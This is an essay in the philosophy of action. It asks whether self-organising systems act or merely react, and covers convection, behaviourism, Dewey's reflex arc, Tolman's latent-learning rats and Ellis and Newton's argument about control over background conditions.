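# Whether self-organising systems act or only react, and whether artificial agents have goals of their own

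## What separates acting from reacting

Philosophers of action, mind and biology distinguish what a system does from what happens in it or to it. A reaction is behaviour that an outside trigger and the system's fixed dispositions fully explain. A sugar cube, for example, dissolves in tea because it fell in and sugar is soluble. An action is behaviour that the system itself originates and guides towards an end, as when someone stirs the tea. Philosophers mostly accept these examples but disagree about what originating and guiding consist in, given that the person stirring is also made of molecules that obey the laws of chemistry.

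Some accounts use self-organisation to explain the difference between acting and reacting. A system is self-organising when interactions among its parts produce an overall pattern that helps to maintain itself. Immanuel Kant applied the word to living things in 1790, arguing that each part of an organism exists by means of the other parts and for their sake. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and early theorist of control systems, brought the term into modern science in 1947. Since the 1990s, several philosophers have used the idea to argue that some physical systems act. Their opponents think either that such systems only react in complicated ways, or that self-organisation is not what separates acting from reacting.

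### Cases that pull apart

A blink and a wink can be the same movement of the eyelid, so the movement alone does not settle which has happened. A puff of air can trigger a blink, whereas a person winks in order to signal something and might have nodded instead. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, draws a similar contrast between jumping and being pushed by the wind. The body may travel the same distance either way, but a person who jumps supplies the force with their own legs.

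For Barandiaran, behaviour counts as action only if it starts inside the system and is subject to a goal or norm, meaning a standard by which it can succeed or fail. The first condition alone is too broad. He points out that the tremor of Parkinson's disease and the convulsions of an epileptic attack start within the person's own body, but nobody counts them as things the person did.

A thermostat seems to have a standard it can fail to meet. It is supposed to switch the heating on when the room falls below twenty degrees and off when the room is warm again. But the householder chose the twenty degrees, and the thermostat's wiring and the room's temperature explain every switch it makes. A tornado forms from the motion of the air and keeps its shape for a while, though nobody designed it or gave it a target. It has no standard by which missing a town, or anything else it does, would count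 as a failure.

The bacterium that swims towards sugar is harder to classify. Its own metabolism powers the swimming, sugar feeds that metabolism, and a bacterium that swims the wrong way may starve. Barandiaran counts this as action, though a basic kind that falls far short of intention. A sceptic can describe the same cell as a kind of thermostat: sugar molecules bind to receptors, the receptors alter the motor, and natural selection produced the whole mechanism. Both descriptions fit the movement that a biologist sees under the microscope, so the choice between them depends on what kind of system the cell is, and watching it for longer will not settle that.

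### Self-organisation in a heated liquid

The most familiar physical example of self-organisation is Rayleigh–Bénard convection, which can occur in a shallow layer of liquid heated from below. The liquid at the bottom warms, becomes lighter than the liquid above it and tends to rise, but its viscosity, or internal friction, resists this motion. While the temperature difference between bottom and top is small, viscosity keeps the layer still and heat passes up through it by conduction. According to *Self-organization, free energy minimization, and optimal grip on a field of affordances*, buoyancy overcomes viscosity once the difference exceeds a critical value, and the whole layer becomes unstable.

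Physicists express the balance between these tendencies in a single quantity, the Rayleigh number:

Ra = gβΔTl³ / (να)

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity, β measures how much the liquid expands as it warms, ΔT is the temperature difference across the layer, l is the layer's depth, ν is the viscosity and α is the rate at which heat spreads through the liquid. The quantities in the numerator help warm liquid rise, while ν and α in the denominator hinder it, because viscosity slows a warm parcel of liquid and the spread of heat cools the parcel and makes it denser. *An Overview of Emergent Order in Far-from-Equilibrium Driven Systems* gives 1708 as the value at which convection begins when the liquid cannot slip along its boundaries. Because depth is cubed, a layer twice as deep needs only an eighth of the temperature difference.

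In any liquid, random motion is always lifting small parcels slightly. Below the threshold, a parcel loses its extra warmth and speed to the surrounding liquid, and the disturbance dies. Above it, the parcel reaches cooler, denser liquid before losing much warmth, so it keeps rising and draws more warm liquid up behind it, while cool liquid sinks elsewhere to take its place. These movements join into regular rolls, or cells, in which liquid rises on one side and sinks on the other. According to *Ecosystem functioning and maximum entropy production*, the cells carry more heat across the layer than conduction alone did.

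Once the cells exist, they affect their own parts. The flow carries each molecule along the roll, and the molecule's motion contributes to the flow that carries its neighbours. Physicists can describe the whole pattern with a few variables, called order parameters. The molecules generate these variables, which in turn constrain the paths the molecules take. A constraint limits or channels what parts can do without itself pushing them, as river banks do with water. *How causal is “circular causality”?* sets out one account on which the cells are new constraints that arise inside the liquid. They prevent the liquid from remaining uniform, but they also allow a portion of it to travel in a circle. Philosophers disagree about whether such a constraint causes anything beyond what the molecules do to one another.

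Barandiaran borrows his definition of self-organisation from Ruiz-Mirazo, who works on the origins of life. It requires many elementary units to interact locally and non-linearly (effects need not be proportional to their causes) and so generate a pattern across the whole. Several constraints maintain the pattern, and the process itself must have produced at least one of them. A jelly set in a mould does not qualify, because it did not make the mould that shapes it. A convecting liquid meets the requirement because it made the convection cells, even though it did not make the dish or the heater that also constrain it.

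The "self" in "self-organising" means only that the liquid's own activity arranges the rolls. The heat enters evenly from below and does not impose their pattern. Barandiaran accepts that this gives convection cells a primitive individuality, but he does not call them agents. The cells vanish when the heat stops, and nothing in the liquid can restore it.

### Triggers and background conditions

The heater illustrates the distinction between triggers and background conditions, which much of the later argument needs. A trigger is an event that sets off an effect, and background conditions are the standing circumstances without which that event would not have been enough. When someone strikes a match and it lights, the strike is the trigger and the oxygen in the room is a background condition. Ellis (2014), in *Enactivism and the New Teleology*, gives the example of an electric light, which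 can be turned on only if there is a good bulb in the socket and the circuit is complete.

A trigger can carry far less energy than the behaviour it sets off. Barandiaran estimates that a whispered word carries about 10⁻⁹ joules, while moving millions of people to another country by external force would take between 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ joules. Yet a word to the right person can send them there, because the travellers supply the energy themselves and the word only releases it. This difference in energy is not enough to distinguish acting from reacting, since a spark that burns down a forest also releases far more energy than it brings, and the forest does not act. But it does suggest that an explanation of behaviour that names only the trigger leaves out most of what made the behaviour possible.

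It is unclear how deep the distinction between triggers and conditions goes. The philosopher David Lewis dismissed separating causes from conditions as "invidious discrimination". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, the traditional view is that striking a match and the presence of oxygen are both causes of the fire, and people mention whichever interests them. Scientists from Venus, where the atmosphere contains no oxygen, might well name the oxygen as the cause without being mistaken. Hart and Honoré proposed a less arbitrary rule, which defines causes as departures from normal conditions.

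The rule matches many everyday judgements. If Byron promises to water a neighbour's plant and does not, people say that his neglect killed it. They do not say this of Chris, who also failed to water the plant but had promised nothing. A defender of the traditional view can reply that both omissions were causes and that the broken promise only makes Byron's worth mentioning. Skow's *Causation, Explanation, and the Metaphysics of Aspect* (2019) asks what makes the striking of a match count as a cause and the oxygen as a background condition.

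This uncertainty about causes and conditions affects both sides of the dispute about action. Someone who explains an animal's behaviour by a stimulus selects one condition among many as the cause and treats the animal's organisation as background. Ellis and his collaborator Natika Newton emphasise the background instead. On their view, a system acts when it rearranges its own background conditions as it needs them, which a lamp cannot do because it cannot replace its own dead bulb. But if the distinction between cause and condition only reflects what interests the observer, a theory of action should not rest on it alone.

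### Patterns, parts and physical causes

Saying that a system keeps itself going requires saying what stays the same while its parts change. The pattern is the overall organisation or process that persists, and the substratum is the physical parts and events that carry the pattern at a given time. Ellis gives the example of a sound wave passing through a wooden door. The wave is a pattern of movement, and its substratum is first the air, then the particles of wood, then the air again.

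Organisms also outlast their materials, but they make the new components that carry their pattern, whereas a sound wave passes to whatever happens to lie next to it and fades. *Unveiling Emergence and Holism in Biology* describes how an organism's regulatory organisation persists for as long as the organism lives, while the organism continually builds and breaks down the components that carry it.

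Multiple realisability means that different substrata can carry the same pattern. *An Interview Regarding Enactivism* (Ellis and Maruszewski, 2024) gives the example of recovery from a stroke, in which the brain reorganises itself so that other neurons take over the role of the damaged ones. More generally, a process A might have x, y or z as its substratum. Ellis concedes that not much follows from this alone. On any one occasion only one substratum, say x, carries the process, so it is natural to conclude that x has all the causal power. To get from multiple realisability to action, he needs a further step explaining how the system comes to use one substratum rather than another.

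Causal closure is the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Suppose someone raises a hand to reach a coffee cup. A physiologist could in principle trace the movement back through muscles and nerves to chemical reactions in the brain. If closure holds, those physical causes were enough to raise the hand. The wish for coffee may still have played a part, because it may be one of the physical events in the chain. But it is harder to say that the whole person started the movement, since the person's parts seem to have been enough to cause it. Philosophers call this the exclusion problem. Ellis accepts this constraint, holding that atoms and molecules in the brain obey the same causal principles as they do elsewhere, and that a theory of self-organisation has to be compatible with this.

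### Two questions and four positions

The dispute is over whether some self-organising systems act in a sense that sugar cubes, thermostats and tornadoes do not, and whether an artificial system could act in that sense. The answers are partly independent. A philosopher may think self-organisation is irrelevant to action and still hold that machines can act. Another may think it is essential and conclude that a machine that others build, power and repair is poorly suited to acting.

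Stimulus-response accounts explain behaviour by incoming stimuli and the organism's conditioning and inborn make-up, so they treat action as a complicated kind of reaction. Ellis and Newton hold that a system acts when it controls the conditions under which its parts interact, and takes up or replaces parts so as to continue or change its pattern. According to Hanna's review, the main thesis of their 2010 book, *How the Mind Uses the Brain*, is that the conscious mind is essentially active, alive, emotive and embodied, where "alive" means that it is a self-organising thermodynamic system.

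According to theories of constraint and autonomy, it is the organised whole that acts. For Barandiaran, that whole must produce and maintain the conditions of its own existence. Juarrero (2000) also takes this kind of view in *Dynamics in Action*, where she rejects the picture of causes as colliding billiard balls. On the fourth position, agency is goal-directed behaviour, whatever the system is made of and however it came to exist.

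Philosophers who share a starting point can still disagree about which systems act. The bacterium meets Barandiaran's criterion. Juarrero counts behaviour as action when it originates in self-organised dynamics characterised by consciousness and meaning, which seems to exclude the bacterium. The fourth position easily includes the bacterium, but anyone who holds it must then decide whether the thermostat acts too.

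## Behaviour as response to stimuli

Stimulus-response psychology began as a dispute about method. Many psychologists of the early twentieth century studied the mind by introspection, in which trained observers reported on their own sensations. If one laboratory failed to reproduce another's findings, psychologists tended to blame the observers' training. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, John B. Watson (1913) objected that physicists would check their apparatus instead. He wanted psychologists to stop studying consciousness and aim to predict and control behaviour.

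Watson's work on colour vision shows the method. An experimenter shows an animal two coloured lights, feeding it at one and punishing it at the other, until it reliably goes to the light with the food. Watson asked whether the animal responds to wavelength or to brightness, which further trials can settle, rather than whether it sees the two colours as a person does. The method also works on people. Someone who insists that two reds look identical may still learn to avoid the one that brings punishment, and in that case the lights differ in some way that affects the person's behaviour.

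Watson hoped that psychologists would eventually predict responses from stimuli, and stimuli from responses. He had tried something similar with wild birds on the Tortugas, where he reared some of the young himself to separate inherited behaviour from habit. He could control a few of the birds' reactions by using nests, eggs and young as stimuli, but he could not control food, light or temperature, and he admitted that he had little success.

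Watson went further in a note at the end of his paper, suggesting that thinking consists of slight movements of the speech muscles, each triggering the next as in any practised habit, so that no process starts in the brain itself. If he was right, no organism originates its behaviour in the way that action seems to require. But he offered this as a hypothesis and conceded that experimenters might never find a practical way to examine such movements.

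### Skinner and the operant

In *Science and Human Behavior* (2014, first published in 1953), B. F. Skinner kept Watson's goals but did not look for a stimulus before every response. One of his examples is drinking a glass of water. An experimenter can make a person almost certain to drink by withholding water for long enough, and can make drinking more likely by heating the room, forcing heavy exercise or putting salt in an earlier meal. Getting the person to drink a great deal beforehand makes another glass very unlikely. The experimenter can arrange and measure all of these conditions without looking inside the person.

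Skinner thought thirst added little to an explanation of why a person drinks. If "thirsty" only means "inclined to drink", the explanation is circular. If thirst is a real bodily condition, it is the middle link in a causal chain: an experimenter withholds water, the person becomes thirsty, and the person drinks. Skinner expected neurologists to describe that link one day, but he argued that tracing the neural events back would lead outside the organism. This is the most persuasive form of the behaviourist case because it allows that inner states exist, but it does not show that they explain nothing. A cause can explain behaviour even if it has causes of its own. The experimenter also had causes for withholding the water, yet withholding it still helps explain why the person drinks.

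A reflex needs a stimulus to elicit it, as a puff of air elicits a blink. Skinner held that much behaviour works differently. He demonstrated this with a hungry pigeon in a box, briefly opening a food tray whenever the bird raised its head above a line it seldom reached. Within a minute or two the pigeon was carrying its head so high that it rarely dropped below the line. Skinner had changed nothing in the box to make the bird raise its head in the first place. In his terms, the pigeon emitted the movement, and the food then made movements of that class more frequent. He called such a class an operant, because the behaviour operates on the environment, and he defined it by its effect, so any movement that takes the head past the line belongs to the same operant.

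An experimenter can build up behaviour that a pigeon would otherwise hardly ever show by rewarding closer and closer approximations to it. Skinner could usually get a hungry pigeon to peck a particular spot on the wall in two or three minutes. He compared the process to natural selection in *Science and Human Behavior*, perhaps for the first time, according to Catania (2003). In both processes, variants come first and their consequences determine which ones recur, so it is a mistake to call his view a theory of reflexes. But the view does not explain where the variants come from, since a pigeon had to raise its head now and then before Skinner could reward the movement. Biologists have since studied the source of such spontaneous behaviour in flies.

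Skinner applied the same idea to purposes. Suppose someone is walking down the street to post a letter. The same walk could serve many purposes, so an observer cannot tell the purpose from the movements alone. Skinner concluded that talk of purpose is talk about the causes of the walk, such as earlier occasions on which similar behaviour got a letter posted. He thought no science could explain behaviour by a goal that lies in the future. (Engineers explain goal-seeking in another way, by feedback that corrects a present error.) Even the walker can be wrong about the purpose, since the main reason for the walk may be that earlier walks led to meetings with somebody important.

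Another of Skinner's pigeon experiments supports this reading. He gave a bird food every fifteen seconds, whatever it was doing. Birds treated this way began to bow, hop from foot to foot or turn sharply to one side, because food had happened to arrive during those movements and made the birds more likely to repeat them. The bowing has no effect on the food delivery, and past coincidence is enough to explain it, even though it looks like an attempt to get food.

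The account is less convincing for new behaviour. A traveller who crosses an unfamiliar city to visit a stranger has never made that journey or met that person, so the journey has no past consequences that could explain it. Skinner could answer that similar behaviour was rewarded before. But without a separate rule for what counts as similar, a behaviourist can always find a precedent afterwards.

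### Three claims about what behaviour depends on

Both defenders and critics of the stimulus-response view often confuse claims of very different strength. The elicitation claim is that the present stimulus sets off the behaviour, given fixed dispositions. For example, a tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick regardless of what happened earlier. The history claim is that behaviour depends on both the present stimulus and the organism's past. Skinner held a version of this claim. Watson sometimes wrote as if the present stimulus were enough to explain behaviour, but he also gave habit a large role, so his considered view is closer to the history claim too.

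The total-state claim is that behaviour depends on what reaches the system and on the whole of its inner condition. Two equations express it:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), x(t))

output at time t = g(s(t))

Here s(t) is the system's total state at moment t, meaning everything inside it that affects what it does later, and x(t) is the input at that moment. The rule f gives the next state from the present state and input, and the rule g gives the behaviour the system produces in a given state.

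Almost any deterministic system fits these equations. Let s(t) be a complete physical description of everything inside a boundary around the system, and let x(t) be everything that crosses the boundary before the next moment. If the system is deterministic, s(t) and x(t) together determine the next state, so a rule f exists, even if nobody can write it down. The system's outward behaviour is part of its physical state, so a rule g exists too. A sugar cube, a thermostat, a bacterium and a person all fit, provided they are deterministic. For a system with some randomness, f gives the probabilities of the possible next states.

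These equations can describe both a system that only responds to input and one that never responds, so the fact that a system fits them doesn't show whether it acts. If f(s, x) = x and g(s) = s, the system repeats each input one step later. If the only states are 0 and 1, with f(s, x) = 1 − s and g(s) = s, the system produces 0, 1, 0, 1 for ever, whatever the input.

The equations also explain why Skinner could do without inner states. Applying f twice gives

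s(2) = f(f(s(0), x(0)), x(1))

and continuing in the same way gives the state at any later time from the starting state and all the inputs since. In a deterministic organism, then, someone who knew its inherited make-up and its entire history could predict its behaviour without ever looking inside. Someone who knew its present state could make the same prediction without asking about its past. If that were all the history claim amounted to, it would be nearly as empty as the total-state claim. Skinner's version has more content because he specified which parts of the history matter. He recognised two ways of conditioning an organism: something rewarding accompanies another stimulus, or it follows the organism's own behaviour. He thought that these exhausted the possibilities.

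If reaction means an outside trigger acting on fixed dispositions, only the elicitation claim implies that all behaviour is reaction. The behaviour of Skinner's pigeon was not reaction in this sense, because the pigeon's dispositions changed during the experiment. A sceptic can reply that the rule f never changes and is the fixed disposition that matters. But then every deterministic system only reacts, by definition, and the word "react" no longer distinguishes a sugar cube dissolving in tea from the person stirring it.

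### Dewey's circuit

Seventeen years before Watson's paper, the philosopher John Dewey argued in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896) that stimulus and response are not separate events, one simply following the other. He took an example from William James, in which a child sees a candle, reaches for it, burns a finger and pulls back. In the usual description, the light is the stimulus for reaching and the burn is the stimulus for pulling back.

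Dewey thought this description began too late, because the child was already looking, and the movements of its eyes, head and body helped to determine what it saw. As it reached, it had to keep its eyes on the candle, and the sight of the candle guided its hand, so seeing and reaching controlled each other throughout. Because of the burn, the child then saw the candle as a light that hurts when touched.

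Dewey's other example is a sudden loud noise. It is a different experience for someone reading a book, hunting, keeping watch alone on a dark night or carrying out a chemical experiment. Hearing it also uses the muscles of the head and ear, so part of the response comes before the stimulus is complete. A person who runs away is still guided by the sound and runs to get rid of it. Dewey concluded that the reflex arc, the supposed path from sensation through the brain to movement, is a broken-off piece of a circuit.

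Dewey argued that "stimulus" and "response" name the parts that events play in reaching or maintaining some end. Physically, there is only a continuous redistribution of matter in motion from the nerve endings to the muscles, and no physical feature marks where the stimulus stops and the response starts. We experience stimulus and response as separate when an activity runs into difficulty. Dewey imagined a child who has reached for bright lights before and has sometimes found a plaything, sometimes food and sometimes a burn. The child hesitates, and for that child, working out what sort of light this is and whether to reach for it are the same problem.

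Cognitive scientists still often use the article (Dong and Chen, 2022, *Deweyan Reflex Arc*). Its argument is very damaging to the elicitation claim. If the same physical event, a noise of the same loudness and pitch, makes the reader look up and the hunter raise a gun, the noise alone does not account for what either does.

The claim about history is easier to defend. Skinner could say that reading and hunting are products of past reinforcement, and add them to the record. But he would still need a list of the organism's past stimuli and rewards, and Dewey's examples suggest that nobody can draw up such a list by looking only at the surroundings. Skinner partly conceded this when he admitted that he could not tell whether something would reinforce a given organism without trying it on that organism.

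Dewey's argument does not affect the total-state claim, because s(t) includes whatever the organism is already doing, and the equations allow the input at one moment to depend on earlier output, as when a child turns its head and sees something new. He also did not try to prove that organisms have real ends. He applied the same analysis to a self-binding reaper, a harvesting machine, and said that his point held whether or not the ends in such cases were real.

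### Rats that learned without food

Stimulus-response theorists liked to compare the nervous system to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones, according to *Goals and Habits in the Brain*. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought this left out the animal. *Place vs. Response Learning* quotes a former student who recalled Tolman saying in a lecture that the theory needed at least an "O", for organism, between the S and the R. His best-known evidence came from a maze experiment that he and C. H. Honzik published in 1930.

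They used three groups of hungry rats. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, another never found any, and the third found none until day 11 and then found it every day. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* plots the results over 22 days, and according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, each rat had one trial a day.

The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors. The rats that never found any improved a little but kept making many errors. For ten days the third group did much the same as the rats that never found food. After a single feeding on day 11, their errors dropped sharply on day 12, as Macmillan's *Latent Learning* describes. They now did as well as the rats that had found food from the beginning. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the third group had been learning the layout all along but had not used what they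 knew until they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

The maze had the same walls and turnings on day 12 as on day 11, but the rats took different turnings, so the result counts against the elicitation claim. Any experiment on learning would do the same, but this one also threatens Skinner's version of the history claim, that animals learn through reinforcement. Although Skinner showed that a trained pigeon stops performing when it is not hungry, hunger cannot explain the change in Tolman and Honzik's rats, because all of them were hungry.

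A behaviourist might point out that one reinforcement can have a large effect, as Skinner had observed. But the third group still made wrong turns in their run on day 11. If the food strengthened whatever the rats had just been doing, it should have strengthened some of those wrong turns too.

A better reply could draw on a suggestion in Skinner's book. He suggested that animals might find almost any feedback from their surroundings reinforcing, as a baby does the tinkle of a bell, because this would prepare them to deal with the environment before they were hungry. A rat might then gain something from exploring a maze with no food in it, which fits the slight improvement in the unfed groups. But blind alleys give feedback too. If everything a rat meets can reinforce it, no experiment could show an animal learning without reinforcement, which makes the theory impossible to refute but removes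 much of its content.

*From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* describes how Clark Hull and Kenneth Spence, the leading stimulus-response theorists of the period, explained behaviour with intervening variables such as habit strength, drive and incentive, each tied to observable events. A theorist who separates habit strength from incentive can explain the sudden drop in errors by saying that the rats built up habits during the ten days without food and that the food then gave them an incentive to use those habits. But this explanation brings back the inner conditions that Skinner wanted to avoid, so it protects the stimulus-response view by moving it towards the total-state claim.

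A more recent mathematical model shows that such an explanation needs nothing like a rat consulting a picture of the maze. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* applies a method in which the animal stores, for each place, how often it can expect to visit every other place from there, with distant visits counting for less. In the usual notation, the value of a place p is

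V(p) = Σ M(p, q) R(q)

where the sum runs over all places q, M(p, q) is the expected number of visits to q starting from p, and R(q) is the reward at q. While a rat wanders without food, it learns M, but R is zero everywhere and so is every V. Food on day 11 makes R positive in the goal box, and the value of each place rises at once according to how readily the goal box follows from it. On day 12 a rat that heads for places of higher value makes few errors. Because M depends on how the rat moved about earlier, different kinds of exploration should have different effects. There is evidence for this from experiments by Karn and Munn, who found that what rats did in a maze before any food appeared strongly affected how they later learned to reach it.

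Other evidence for maps in the head is less secure than the 1930 result. In a later experiment using the sunburst maze, Tolman and his colleagues trained 56 rats on a roundabout route to food, then blocked it to see whether they would take a shortcut. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis of repetitions of the experiment, found that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. Latent learning is compatible with something much simpler than a map that an animal can use to work out new routes.

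It is also unclear whether Tolman saw himself as leaving behaviourism. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that philosophers and psychologists distort his paper on cognitive maps when they read it as a renunciation. The maze experiment is consistent with that argument. It weakens the idea that animals learn only through reinforcement, but not the broader claim that their behaviour depends on their history, since ten days of unrewarded wandering are also part of a rat's history.

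The total-state claim is compatible with both Dewey's argument and the rat experiments, because s(t) can include the ongoing activity, the habits and the table of expected visits. Critics sometimes write as though they had refuted this claim too. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theory of agency from the company Wyrde AI, argues that a stimulus-response view can explain a local reaction but struggles when behaviour stays organised around an aim, or when the right response is to wait. This is a fair objection to the elicitation claim, but not to the total-state claim. A system whose total state includes an aim and a record of what it is waiting for still satisfies the two equations, as does a rock. Anyone who thinks that the system acts and the rock does not has to explain how their states come about differently.

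## Action as a system's control over its own conditions

Ellis and Newton base their explanation on a system's control over its own background conditions. Ellis argued for this in *Can Dynamical Systems Explain Mental Causation?* (2001) and in his book *Curious Emotions* (2005). He and Newton wrote the argument out in symbols in their 2010 book, and he was still defending it in 2024.

Ellis and Maruszewski write that Ellis began the argument with multiple realisability, which he found insufficient by itself. He then came across the philosopher Robert Francescotti's argument, from the late 1990s, that the pattern making up a cause is necessary or sufficient for its effect, whichever small parts carry that pattern. John Mackie had shown years earlier that a cause is necessary and sufficient only under certain assumed background conditions. Ellis combined these points with Stuart Kauffman's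 theory of self-organisation and concluded that if a living system could alter the background conditions itself, it could continue its pattern with one substratum whenever another was missing.

### The argument step by step

The passages that Hanna quotes from the 2010 book use four letters. R is a pattern of activity (the letter stands for "relational"), O is an outcome, BC means background conditions, and P1, P2 and P3 are physical substrata that could each carry R. A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome cannot happen without it, and sufficient if the outcome must happen with it. The argument then goes as follows:

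1. A physical cause is sufficient for its effect only if certain background conditions hold.
2. Any one of P1, P2 and P3 can carry R and so lead to O, but each can do so only under its own background conditions.
3. In a self-organising system, R controls some of those conditions. If P1 cannot carry R, R arranges the conditions so that P2 or P3 can.
4. So no single P is necessary for O, because another could have taken its place. Nor is any single P sufficient for O, because it also needs conditions that R sets up.
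5. R is both necessary and sufficient for O, given the background conditions that R does not control.
6. Whichever P is carrying R remains a complete physical cause of what follows, under the conditions that hold at the time. Causal closure is therefore safe.

Ellis concludes that such a system acts as a whole, and that its behaviour is more than a series of reactions among its parts.

An organism's chemistry contains shunts, alternative pathways that come into use when the usual reaction fails. When Ellis says that R arranges the conditions, this means that the system's organisation makes such a substitution happen, not that the pattern is something extra that moves the molecules. Ellis also accepts that ordinary chemical reactions in the embryo originally gave the organism this organisation.

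The argument has to answer the exclusion problem, which Ellis takes from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. If P1 is sufficient for O, nothing beyond P1 can be necessary for it, so R contributes nothing. Ellis replies that P1 and R can each be necessary and sufficient for O, depending on which conditions are held fixed. If the conditions that P1 needs are in place and stay in place, P1 is necessary and sufficient for O. If only the conditions outside R's control are held fixed, R is necessary and sufficient for O, and P1 is neither.

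Ellis adds that on any particular occasion R is inseparable from the substratum carrying it, so R is sufficient for whatever that substratum is sufficient for. He denies that the two are identical, since something can be true of a process and false of its parts. For example, an ocean wave can travel for miles while the water in it moves only slightly up and down. A defender of Kim can accept this example and still doubt that R causes anything its parts do not.

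Ellis is stricter than the many writers on self-organisation who say that a higher level of organisation "constrains" what happens at a lower one. In *Non-consummatory Motivations* (2008), he reported such claims without objecting to them. By 2014 he thought that such vague talk could be misleading or even meaningless, since the bulb and wiring of an electric light also constrain what its switch can do. His complaint is fair when the word is used loosely, but it does not affect Barandiaran's stricter definition of self-organisation.

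### A constructed example

An invented example shows how much control over conditions can achieve. Suppose a cell can live on any of three sugars. Each sugar feeds its own chain of reactions and can enter the cell only through its own kind of channel. The cell can keep only one kind of channel open at a time. Each day, each sugar is present with probability 0.6, independently of the others. R is the cell's metabolism, P1, P2 and P3 are the three chains of reactions, the open channel is the background condition, and O is the cell's survival to the end of the day.

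If the first channel is always open, the cell survives the day only when the first sugar is present, which happens 60% of the time. If instead the cell opens a channel to suit whatever sugar is there, it dies only when all three are missing. The probability of that is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064, so the cell survives with a probability of

1 − 0.4³ = 0.936

or 93.6%. The difference grows with time. Over ten days, the cell with the fixed channel has a chance of survival of 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, while the cell that switches has a chance of 0.936¹⁰, or about 52%.

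This benefit arises only if the conditions change in a way that depends on which sugar the cell can use. A cell that opened a channel at random each morning would still survive only 60% of the time, because the channel would be no more likely to match the available sugar.

The example also makes the claims about necessity and sufficiency easier to check. The first sugar is missing on 40% of days, and the switching cell survives 84% of those, so the first chain of reactions is not necessary. It is not sufficient either, because the cell cannot use sugar outside a closed channel. But R is not sufficient on its own, because there is no sugar on 6.4% of days. Ellis and Newton's conclusion holds only if the presence of at least one usable sugar counts among the conditions that R does not control.

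The claim that R is necessary is less informative than it seems here, because the outcome is the continuation of the cell's metabolism. This is close to claiming that a cell has to be alive in the morning to be alive in the evening. The claim is more informative when the outcome is something other than the pattern's own survival, such as the movement of an arm, because it is then an open question whether the outcome requires the whole pattern.

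A short program could do the same switching by checking for the three sugars in turn and opening the channel for the first one it found. A laboratory device running this program would also succeed 93.6% of the time. The program does not need the sugars to keep running, whereas the cell's metabolism depends on the sugar it lets in. Ellis could point to this difference, but an engineer can build that dependence into a device too. For example, a controller at a remote weather station could draw electricity from a solar panel, a wind turbine or a fuel cell. It would connect whichever source was working and run on the electricity from that source. The controller's running is R, the three sources are the substrata, and the positions of the switches are background conditions.

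Ellis might object that this controller, unlike a living cell, cannot replace its own broken circuits. But that difference concerns how many of its own conditions a system controls, and the argument includes no minimum. A sceptic can also describe the cell's switching as a reaction, triggered by the missing sugar and produced by a fixed disposition to open another channel. The six steps establish that some systems keep an outcome steady by changing their means. This distinguishes a cell from a sugar cube but not from the controller, so Ellis needs a further reason to say that the cell acts and the controller does not.

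### From keeping going to acting

Ellis's biological examples raise the same difficulty. In drug addiction, the receptors on nerve cells change in size and number, which offsets the oversupply of a substance in the brain. When experimenters transplant brain cells from one embryo to a different region of another, the cells become the kind that belongs there. Both cases fit Ellis's idea of a system that rearranges its parts to maintain a larger pattern. But nobody would say that changing their receptors is something drug users do, in the way that taking the drug is.

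Ellis accepts that purpose extends well beyond deliberate human action. He counts the regulation of heartbeat and blood pressure, the development of an embryo, and even the balance of an ecosystem as purposeful, and thinks none of these requires consciousness. His position is consistent, but purpose in his sense does not distinguish a deliberate act such as a wink from an automatic process such as a heartbeat.

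Ellis and Newton therefore look at two levels. In a review of their book, Matyja (2011) describes a "micro" level, at which the organism reorganises its own parts, and a "macro" level, at which the whole organism deals with its environment. Ellis and Newton argue that a workable theory of mind has to connect the two, and for Ellis the connection is motivation. If something has upset an organism's internal balance, the organism may move away from it, destroy it, or find something else that restores the balance. Like P1, P2 and P3, these are different routes to the same outcome, but they run through the organism's surroundings.

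Ellis gives the example of wanting to hear Tchaikovsky's Sixth Symphony. A behaviourist would look for the stimulus that set off this desire and the history of conditioning that made that stimulus effective. Ellis reports that he first feels a certain way, and then wants music that suits the feeling. He could drive to a concert hall or put on a record, and either would satisfy him. His report does not refute the behaviourist, since something may have caused the feeling, and people are often poor judges of why they want things. But it illustrates his view that a stimulus-response explanation leaves out a state of the person that gives several quite different movements the same purpose.

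In the 2005 book *Curious Emotions*, Ellis applies this to emotion in general. According to Dempsey's review, Ellis defines an emotion as a process by which an organism monitors how well it is maintaining its various patterns and forms a sense of what it needs to do about its surroundings. On this definition, emotions "actively seek out usable environmental affordances" rather than just responding to stimuli. The psychologist J. J. Gibson introduced the word affordance for what a thing allows a creature to do with it. To a tired walker, a bench, a low wall and a fallen log all afford sitting, though they look different. The walker's tiredness explains why these objects matter at that moment and why one can stand in for another.

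Newton had a similar view of how people understand objects. Infants sort objects by whether they can suck or throw them, and older children and adults by imagining what they could do with them. Ellis gives the example of a blind person exploring with a stick. The stick reveals the shape of the ground by meeting resistance, but the person has to move it first, and explaining why they moved it one way and not another requires saying what they were trying to do.

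### Motivation before the stimulus

Ellis thinks that seeing starts with an organism's needs. A stimulus-response account starts with light, because a person in the dark sees an object only once light reaches the eye, so the light seems to cause the seeing. On Ellis's account, the organism's needs have already determined which sorts of object are worth looking for. If something arrives that may be important, the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, arouses areas concerned with emotion and motivation. These activate the frontal lobe, and a search begins for what the object could be. The parietal lobe, further back, then helps to form a vague image of it.

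Meanwhile, the signals from the eyes have produced a pattern of activity in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. Ellis holds that a person consciously sees the object only when this pattern and the image begin to match, or "resonate". If they do not match, the person has only a mental image of something absent. He says the response comes first and then acts on the incoming signals to produce a stimulus. Dewey had similarly argued that listening helps to determine what a person hears. But Dewey was mainly discussing what "stimulus" and "response" mean, whereas Ellis makes a claim about the order of events in the brain, which measurements could contradict.

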